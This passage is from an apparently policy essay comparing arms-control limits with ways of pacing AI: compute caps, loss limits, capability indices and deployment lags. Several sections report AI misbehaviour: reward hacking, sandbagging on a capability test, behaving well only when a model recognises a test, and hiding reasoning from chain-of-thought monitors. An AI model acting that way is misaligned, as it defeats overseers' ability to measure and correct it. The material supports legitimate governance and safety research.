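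This rule counted some missiles as more dangerous than they were, but it meant that neither country needed to inspect any warheads. It worked because a country that wanted to put more warheads on a missile would first want to test it that way, and the other country would see the test. The rule did not stop either country from improving the accuracy of missiles that were already counted.

### What nuclear test bans slowed and missed

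Limits on nuclear tests are older than limits on MIRV tests and have a longer record. The opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a record of hearings from the early 1960s, assumes that "weapons development and testing go hand in hand". The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and went on developing warheads, including the small ones that made MIRV practical. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

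Later limits had more effect on new designs. From 1976 the two countries limited their underground tests to a maximum of 150 kilotons, and in 1992 the United States stopped explosive testing. Its last warhead with a newly designed nuclear explosive, the W88 for the Trident II missile, had entered production in 1988. Since testing stopped, the American weapons laboratories have maintained and modified designs they had already tested. They use computer simulations, which they can check against the records of more than 1,000 past explosions.

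A test ban does little to stop a country from building a weapon simple enough to trust without a test. The United States tested its complicated plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, but dropped a simpler uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first. South Africa later built six uranium bombs without an explosive test.

A ban on explosive tests also misses improvements to parts that can be developed without them. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the Navy's new fuze, introduced after explosive testing had ended, made the W76 warhead about three times as effective against the hardest silos. The fuze only determines when the warhead explodes, so the laboratories did not have to change the nuclear design. A limit on missile flights might have slowed the new fuze.

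Finally, test bans favour whoever has tested most. China carried out 45 nuclear tests, finishing in July 1996, and two months later signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is still not in force. A halt to AI experiments would similarly leave each developer with the methods it had already proved, so today's leading companies would keep much of their advantage.

### What counts as a flight test in AI

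A useful limit on testing must apply to an activity that developers cannot skip, that outsiders can see, and that happens before the dangerous system exists. Large training runs, small experiments and evaluations of finished models each meet some of these conditions, but none meets all three.

Large training runs are the easiest to see because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. But a training run leaves a finished model, whereas a flight test uses up the missile and leaves only knowledge. Governments could have allowed several MIRV flight tests and still stopped the weapon in time, but they would have to stop the first AI training run that could produce the dangerous ability.

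Developers can also learn a good deal about a large run without carrying it out. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Small runs therefore play a similar role to the weapons laboratories' simulations. If governments delay only the large runs, researchers can keep finding better methods while they wait. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this builds up an overhang of unused methods. Progress could come in a burst when officials approve the next run, and rivals could steal the methods before then.

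Evaluations of finished models seem most like flight tests, since both involve trying out the product and recording what it does, but a company can use a model that nobody has evaluated, so banning evaluations would only make dangers harder to discover. Evaluations are more useful for deciding when other limits should apply, though they may be getting less reliable even for that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

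Smaller experiments that show whether a new method works serve the purpose closest to that of a missile flight test. A company will not put an untried method into its largest training run, just as an air force will not deploy an untried missile. These experiments produce knowledge, and stopping them would slow the growth of capability per unit (q) itself. If inspectors had records of the experiments, they could borrow SALT II's rule and assume that a developer uses its best tested method in every training run. But the experiments are hard to detect because they may need only a handful of chips.

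### How much compute new methods have needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured the size of such experiments. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper. Where he could, he also recorded the speed of the hardware.

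Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. At the speed MIRI assumes, a single H100 could now do them in about half a day. Nine of the 36 innovations are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them with almost no operations and did not have to train a whole model.

Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. A cap at either eight H100s or the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them. GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes today.

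His catalogue can also be used to check the thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty. The table below compares each cap with the total operations in a paper, and includes the nine innovations with negligible operations at every level. The last column uses the speed MIRI assumes for 16 H100s, the largest cluster its draft would leave unmonitored.

| Cap on total operations | Innovations within the cap (of 36) | Innovations from 2024 within the cap (of 8) | Time on 16 H100s |
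|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 0 | 2 hours |
| 10²¹ | 18 | 0 | 18 hours |
| 10²² | 24 | 1 | 1 week |
| 10²³ | 29 | 3 | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | 8 | 2 years |

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty would not have prevented any of the 36 innovations. Two thirds of them would not even have needed an inspector's approval, which is required under the draft for runs of 10²² operations or more. The treaty's limits on scale would therefore have done little to slow the growth in efficiency that MIRI is worried about.

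Newer innovations have needed more computation. Seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 10²² operations, and Barnett finds that the number of operations needed for a typical innovation, excluding those that needed almost none, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow progress noticeably, and it would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for leading models in 2025.

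Limits on hardware cover some work that limits on operations miss. Methods for spreading a training run over many chips take few operations to test, but researchers have to test them on many chips at once. One of the methods in Llama 3 used a negligible number of operations but hardware equal to about 480 H100s. But of the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives hardware figures, 15 fitted on the equivalent of 16 H100s or fewer.

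### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's totals include only the experiments that researchers published. They leave out failed attempts, early trials, the earlier work on which each innovation builds, and often the later checks at full scale. Barnett also excluded post-training, the source of much recent progress, and could not see what the closed companies do. These omissions make innovation appear to have taken less compute than it did.

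The main source of error in the other direction is that researchers had little reason to economise on compute. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner and use their chips for longer. They might also turn to ideas that need little compute to test, as DeepSeek turned to software to work around the slow links between H800 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls probably do not slow it much in rival countries.

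A count of innovations also treats them all as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of a decade's measured gain to the transformer, which was among the innovations that took the least compute to develop. That strengthens Barnett's conclusion. But a small experiment may not reveal how useful a method is. Researchers introduced multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, in 2019. Epoch AI notes that they tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so the benefit was not obvious until models grew. Under a tight compute cap, researchers could still have invented the method but might not have noticed that it mattered.

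The idea that AI progress comes from a steady supply of inventions may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the measured gains, and a few changes that work best at large scale for much of the rest. If so, a limit on experiments would have to cover generating and filtering data, which can take a lot of compute but doesn't resemble testing a new design.

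### Research compute and the speed of progress

Even if each experiment fits under a cap, a company may not be able to run as many as it needs. A company that tries 100 ideas to find one good one needs compute for all 100, but Barnett's catalogue includes only the one that worked.

Tadepalli makes this argument with an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, who discussed the productivity of Anthropic's staff in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Let L be research labour, whether by people or AI, and C the compute for research. The speed of software progress S is then proportional to

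L^0.55 × C^0.45

AI progress needs both researchers to come up with ideas and chips to test them. If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast with the same compute, and four times as fast if compute also quadruples. Halving compute while labour stays the same slows progress by 27%.

The equation changes how one reads the evidence from Anthropic. METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers can test many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips for them. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased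 its research compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. Under that assumption, the equation attributes 55% of their joint contribution to AI and 45% to compute. METR's 80% then divides into 44% of the acceleration from AI and 36% from compute.

Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. The case rests on an assumption that outsiders cannot check. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This fits a large increase in research compute, but the figure also includes the cost of serving customers. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, Anthropic may have added fewer than the equation suggests, and AI would deserve more of the credit.

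The acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives METR's range as 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Companies with little compute provide some support for the general idea. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The equation predicts that a company with a tenth of the compute and equal labour would progress at about a third of the pace. But such companies can stay closer to the leaders than this implies, because they can hire experienced researchers and distil stronger models.

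*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that experts disagree wildly about whether AI could speed up its own development through software alone or whether a shortage of compute would stop it. Barnett and Tadepalli can both be largely right. A cap on research compute would delay innovations but probably not prevent most of them. It would need to cover all the compute a developer uses for research, not only single training runs.

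### Capping research compute

The most detailed proposal for such a cap is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). It would let companies own as many chips as they like but restrict the share used to make models more capable. Companies would have to shift the rest to other work, such as serving customers and safety research.

Enforcement would start with each company logging every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, who started the job and what it was for. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and classify each job. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The report would also describe a random sample of projects the company had classified as unrelated to capability. Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry legal consequences. They suggest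 starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later moving the figures into companies' financial disclosures.

In their made-up example, a company without a cap devotes 66% of its compute to capability work, including a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training. On the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration driven by AI doing AI research, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, but they want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

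Tadepalli's equation gives a similar result. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% leaves 23% of the research compute, and if labour stays the same, software progress runs at about half its former speed. The slowdown could be larger, because AI systems are doing more and more of the research and also run on the capped compute. If they did all the research and their output fell in proportion to their compute, progress would run at 23% of its former speed.

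Unlike a cap on the amount of research compute, a cap on its share lets research compute grow with the company's total. If that total grows fourfold a year, as You estimates for Anthropic's spending, 15% of it will equal the original 66% after about 13 months. The company would still have far less research compute than without the cap, so the relative slowdown would last. But to keep research compute constant, regulators would have to cut the permitted share by three quarters every year. SALT I had the same problem, but with growth in q instead of N.

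Lifland argues that verified disclosure is worth having even if governments choose another limit. To check a ban on large training runs, or a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, auditors also need to know what all the company's chips are doing. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on chips the auditors are not watching.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well staff oversee AI agents. The company plans to have independent evaluators verify these figures, and says it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

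### Safety work, auditing and secrecy

The hardest part of capping capability work may be deciding what counts as capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer, began largely as research on making AI follow human intentions, but it also turned language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Research into how a model works internally could similarly produce a safer model or a more efficient one, and researchers often cannot know which in advance.

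Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that they cannot define this category crisply and that many cases are borderline. Their strict approach makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety research, but it makes some valuable safety work compete with training for the same 15%. A looser definition would protect that work but give companies more room to choose convenient labels. Even an honest company would drift toward those labels, because the people who classify the jobs know which answer their colleagues want.

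A company could misdescribe the work auditors see or hide other work from them. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown if a company were determined to cheat, but they believe additional measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company limited to 15% could be using 21%. Its software would then improve about 16% faster than it would at 15%, according to Tadepalli's equation. That would weaken the cap but leave most of the slowdown intact.

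Auditing a single company is also much easier than auditing its rivals abroad. In 1970 the United States could watch Soviet missile tests without Soviet permission. No country can watch another's AI experiments from a distance, so an international cap would require on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused during SALT I.

The records that auditors need are also sensitive, because a log of every experiment shows which ideas a company considers promising and which have failed. A competitor would pay a great deal to know either. Companies will therefore demand confidentiality, as Anthropic did with METR, and the public will have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence. Publishing only broad totals reduces the risk of helping competitors, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the classification was fair.

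### Banning research on algorithms

If compute caps do not prevent most innovations, governments could ban some of the research directly. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes advanced AI cheaper to build or the treaty harder to enforce. In his study of the 36 innovations, Barnett concludes that compute caps probably need to be combined with legal measures to slow algorithmic progress, though he does not propose a particular ban.

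A legal ban can work even if some experiments go undetected. If publishing, funding or selling the results became illegal, most companies and universities would stop experimenting, and insiders could report those that did not. That would end the large organised efforts, which matter most if Barnett is right that new methods need more compute each year. Of the 36 innovations he studied, 29 came from industry, and companies have more to lose from breaking the law than lone researchers do.

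The ban would be much less effective against small groups. Universities produced seven of the innovations, including FlashAttention, a widely used method that speeds up one of the transformer's main calculations. A few people with modest hardware could continue such work, much of which is mathematics and ordinary programming. The scope of the ban would also be hard to define, because a method that saves compute in a language model may do the same in weather forecasting or drug research.

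Governments have some experience restricting knowledge. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if the government did not fund the work. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but gave up after a newspaper published similar information. Secrecy failed to contain the basic idea, though a magazine article still left a reader very far from a working bomb. A published AI training method is much closer to a finished product, because anyone with enough chips and data can put it straight into code.

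In 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted three years, and officials exempted some projects. It applied to public grants, which most of that research depended on. The leading AI companies pay for their own experiments, so a government would need a criminal or regulatory ban to pause them. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a First Amendment challenge.

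A ban would also affect who learns about new methods. Open publication lets rivals copy a method, but it also lets outside researchers find its flaws and officials judge how quickly a compute cap is going out of date. Banning only publication would slow universities and small firms most, because the leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret. Those companies could carry on with less outside scrutiny.

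## Limits on measured capability

A ban on research works only if officials know what researchers are doing. A limit on a model's capability needs less of this knowledge, because a model that is too capable breaks the rule however its developer built it. START I made a similar change when it limited warheads as well as launchers. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which measure of capability such a limit should use.

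### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a measure of capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a program to compress a huge amount of text. Compressing text is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, since a program that predicts the next fragment well needs to store very little to reproduce it. Pachocki wants developers to compare how well their models predict and to base shared safety standards partly on the result.

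Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for each of the n fragments in a test text, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

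If a model assigned every correct fragment a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.693. OpenAI's strongest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761 on the company's own code, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 47% and 48% per fragment. This small difference compounds over a long text, so for a program of 1,000 fragments, the unreleased model assigns the whole correct text a probability about four trillion times higher.

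Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months at the pace since February 2026, compared with 17 to 28 months at the slower pace of the previous years.

Pachocki proposed an industry standard with a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" (reproduced in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. Pachocki did not set the first limit or name anyone to judge whether developers had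 reached the milestone, and several OpenAI employees told critics that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

A limit on loss closes one gap in a compute cap, because a developer with a more efficient training method still has to stop at the same loss and only saves money. Loss also gives earlier warning than most tests. Developers can forecast it from small runs and track it during a large one, so they could stop before reaching the limit, whereas most practical tests don't give useful results on a half-trained model.

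### The four weaknesses Pachocki names

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges: losses are hard to compare between companies, are not tied to tests that officials could act on, and leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Losses are hard to compare across companies mainly because their tokenizers, the programs that split text into fragments, differ. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 240. The average loss per fragment is 0.8 if one company's tokenizer splits the file into 300 fragments, and 0.6 if the other's splits it into 400. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per fragment would make its models look closer to the limit. Dividing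 the total loss by the number of characters removes this effect. Companies would also need to use the same test text, which none of their models had seen in training. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide one.

Comparisons between one company's models can also be doubtful. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this change. OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

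Loss is detached from practical tests, and this matters more for a limit than for research because a negotiator would have to choose the limit without knowing which abilities it prevented. An official who learns that a model has a loss of 0.70 does not know whether it can break into a power company's network. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

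The lowest possible loss, or floor, is also unknown, which adds to that uncertainty. Loss can never fall to zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the names a programmer chooses. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text would remove about 24% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but 7% if it is 0.30. The published losses do not show the floor, so the improvement could be large or modest.

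Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about the floor or the missing link to practical tests, because both only make it unclear when a limit should start, and they think the case for slowing down is already clear. Progress after pretraining is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. If OpenAI's curve is right, a limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly everything the company released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models.

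### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return. He considers loss excellent for research and forecasting but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main evidence is a comparison of the losses OpenAI reported with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
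|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

With a limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have trained o3 but not GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's own figures show a smaller reversal. An internal model from August 2026 has a loss of 0.238 and scores 175.8, while Opus 5.5 has a higher loss, 0.243, and a higher score, 177.4. METR also pointed out in November that OpenAI's loss has recently improved faster without an equal speed-up in its index scores. Loss and finished capability improve together over several years, but not closely enough for a rule about particular models to use one in place of the other.

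Kaplan also expects developers to distort pretraining loss once a limit depends on it. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally lower the loss by gradually shrinking the adjustments to the parameters. A developer could change the timing of this step, train the model partly for another objective, or let its training data differ in format from the test text. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan thinks each of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers never see pretraining loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. A developer could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

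In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company could distort its measured loss by building a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. If the model gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Auditors would catch that trick, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data. They might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Auditors could not always tell distortion from ordinary research, since a developer may have good technical reasons to train a model on more than next-fragment prediction.

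Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities its developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that a determined developer could sabotage the measurement but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Both believe a limit covering only pretraining is not enough.

### Reinforcement learning as the uncounted route

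Kaplan's most serious warning is that developers under such a limit could take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and put it through much more reinforcement learning. They could even move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count towards the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's related worry that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

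As with MIRV under SALT I, developers would shift effort to what the limit does not count, in this case the gains from later training. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two years before Pachocki's proposal, just as American engineers had developed MIRV before the freeze. A loss limit would therefore not create this route, but it would free chips and researchers to pursue it, much as the freeze may have led the Soviet Union to put more of its missile budget into MIRVs.

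In both cases, the way of gaining capability that the limit doesn't count may also be the more dangerous one. MIRVs gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Reinforcement learning can make a model behave worse when its rewards are badly designed. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks with automatic rewards, and if even one task rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. Kaplan links some of the misbehaviour developers have recently reported to such faulty tasks.

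He supports the warning with an automated alignment audit, in which AI systems probe a model for misaligned behaviour and lower scores are better. The audit covered four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. From the smallest pretrained model to the largest, they scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). On this evidence, stronger pretraining makes alignment training work better, and a policy that favours weak pretrained models with heavy reinforcement learning would be a poor choice.

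The evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better. On the other side, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning shows. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will improve with pretraining too. He may be right on balance, but to settle the question, developers would need to measure misbehaviour and monitoring together in more models.

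Larsen and colleagues are less worried about the same gap. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown needs other limits too, but that a loss limit would still be better than nothing. Their judgement depends on companies adding those other limits later. SALT I is a discouraging precedent, since the superpowers took nineteen years to add a limit on warheads.

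### Limits that apply after pretraining

The main alternatives measure different things at different stages, and they depend on different people to do the measuring.

| Limit | What evaluators measure | When | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Scores on many benchmarks | After some or all of post-training | Governments, outside evaluators or developers |
| Threshold in a safety framework | A particular dangerous ability | Usually before release, sometimes before internal use | Mostly the developer |
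| Deployment lag | Time since a model finished training | Before the developer uses it for AI research | The developer, with an auditor checking |
| Deployment freeze | Whether a model is above a set level of capability | Before the developer uses it for AI research | Evaluators, with an auditor checking its use |
| Limit on assessed risk | The chance of serious harm from a company's activities | Repeatedly, as models and safeguards change | Independent risk assessors |

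A limit on a broad index would apply to o3 as well as GPT-4.5, because the index reflects capability added by post-training. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with an index such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that research humans oversee. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would also test unreleased models, because the strongest models may be doing research long before the public sees them. A common ceiling on the index would currently restrict Anthropic first, because its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. However, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

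*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, which also developed Plan A. One of its proposals would require American companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. The government would track capability with an index like the ECI, preferably including some private benchmarks, and adjust these shares if progress was too fast or too slow. An error in the index would lead officials to set the wrong shares, which they could correct later. Under a hard ceiling on capability, a company could already have built a forbidden model by the time officials found the error.

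Companies can use better training methods to get around a compute cap but not an index limit, provided that the tests measure the abilities those methods improve. But an index limit applies to each model, so a company can still run more copies of a permitted model, run them for longer, or give them better tools. In C = N × q, the limit caps q but not N. Measured by how many people a company can replace or how many networks it can attack at once, total capability can keep rising with the number of chips. A limit on research compute or on chips would restrict some of that growth.

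Safety frameworks take a narrower approach, setting thresholds for specific dangerous abilities such as helping people to make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, or automating AI research. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place before developing the model further or releasing it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, so it released the model with tighter security and filters on dangerous requests.

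That case shows what these thresholds do well and how little they restrain capability. The thresholds refer directly to a harm, so a developer cannot avoid them by training more efficiently. Anthropic also acted before it had proof. But the company wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and then released the model. A framework threshold usually determines how a company must handle a capability, and the company can rewrite the framework. Such thresholds can also miss dangers that nobody listed.

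### How reliable capability tests are

MIRI objected to capability limits because a developer can find out what a model does only after training it. Frequent tests reduce this problem, since evaluators can test checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and stop the run if a score is close to the limit. But capability can jump sharply between two checkpoints, and the developer keeps every checkpoint. Officials therefore need to set the limit somewhat below the capability they fear, as they do with a compute cap.

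Test scores also depend on how hard the evaluator tries to get good ones. A model may do far better with more time, better instructions or tools. A rule that counted only scores from the developer's usual settings would miss abilities that a customer or a thief could bring out later. An AI rule could instead rely on past tests, as SALT II's rule for missile types did, and give every copy of a model the highest score that any evaluator had obtained from it under any settings.

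A low score can also be deliberate. The evaluation group Apollo Research reported in 2024 that several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave more wrong answers on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities. Pachocki expects models to become still better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, or hide an ability. Further training on the task, of the kind Larsen and colleagues suggest for pretraining limits, can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, but a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks it.

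A raw pretrained model is less likely to distort its loss than its score on a task, because testers measure loss from the probabilities the model gives to ordinary text, before later training has taught it much about tests. A developer can still distort the figure. Even so, the lower risk of distortion by the model is a reason to keep measuring loss, even if Kaplan is right that it makes a poor limit.

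Benchmarks also run out. The ECI builds on the method in Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which relates a model's expected score to its capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Near the top of a test, evaluators can hardly tell a small improvement from a very large one. The number *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and a model's capability rises from one unit below the benchmark's difficulty to one unit above it, its score rises from 27% to 73%, or about 92 more correct answers on a test of 200 questions. If another model improves just as much, from four units above the difficulty to six, its score rises from 98.2% to 99.8%, or about three more correct answers, a difference that a few badly written questions can hide.

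Harder benchmarks can extend the scale, but someone has to write them, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The problem is worst for the models a limit is meant to restrict. A task that takes a skilled person several weeks is expensive to set and mark, and evaluators need many such tasks to get a reliable score. New tests can also change the estimates for old models, so a treaty with a numerical ceiling would have to specify whether the ceiling changes when the scale does.

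### Deployment lags and freezes

Some proposals avoid much of this difficulty by setting a minimum age for models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a deployment lag of X months as a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it is at least X months old or no more capable than models that are. A freeze instead bars companies from using any model above a set level of capability for AI research. Either rule can cover only use inside the company or use by customers as well.

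Lifland and colleagues suggest a lag of about nine months before a new model helps to build the next one. The lag is meant to weaken the feedback loop between successive models. They argue that it would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own aims. Researchers could use the nine months to study the model.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a much shorter waiting period. The developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the auditor does not need a copy of the model to confirm which one the developer tested. For the next 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 in later years, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule would cover a family of models once any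 of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

A lag in using new models slows progress more as AI takes over more of the research. If models helped little, even a long lag would hardly matter. Suppose instead that AI assistance doubles a company's effective research labour every nine months while its research compute stays the same. A company that has to use nine-month-old models then has half the labour it would otherwise have had. By the equation that Tadepalli uses, its software would improve about 32% more slowly. A 90-day wait would slow improvement by about 12% and a 10-day wait by about 1.4%, so a short wait would mainly provide time for testing.

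This explains much of how a lag compares with the 15% cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose. A cap immediately takes chips away from research, whether people or AI systems are doing it. elifland and romeo rate the cap as about as good as a lag or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the lag's longer-term benefits. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use to moving compute away from research. Stein-Perlman ranks compute caps first and lags second, and puts both well ahead of limits on how capable a trained model may be.

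Capability can also improve despite a lag. A company can improve the tools around an old model or run more copies of it. If the rule covers only internal use, researchers may be able to use a competitor's newer model. annawang's version lets a developer keep training a checkpoint during the wait, so the model can improve while nobody is allowed to use it. It allows this because blocking training would encourage developers to file fewer checkpoints and would cause unused methods to build up.

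A lag also lets the permitted capability rise every month, since today's newest model will be nine months old next summer. A freeze holds the level steady but requires evaluators to measure capability. Both rules require somebody to decide what counts as AI research, and auditors could catch forbidden uses only with verified compute accounts like those Lifland proposes.

### Limits on assessed risk

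Capability is itself a proxy for the chance of disaster, which also depends on a company's security, its monitoring and how it trains and uses its models. Lifland and colleagues regard a direct limit on risk as the ideal system if governments could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and a law might require each company to keep its existential risk below, for example, 1% per month. That rate would compound to about 11% over a year, so the figure is more an illustration of the method than a comfortable target.
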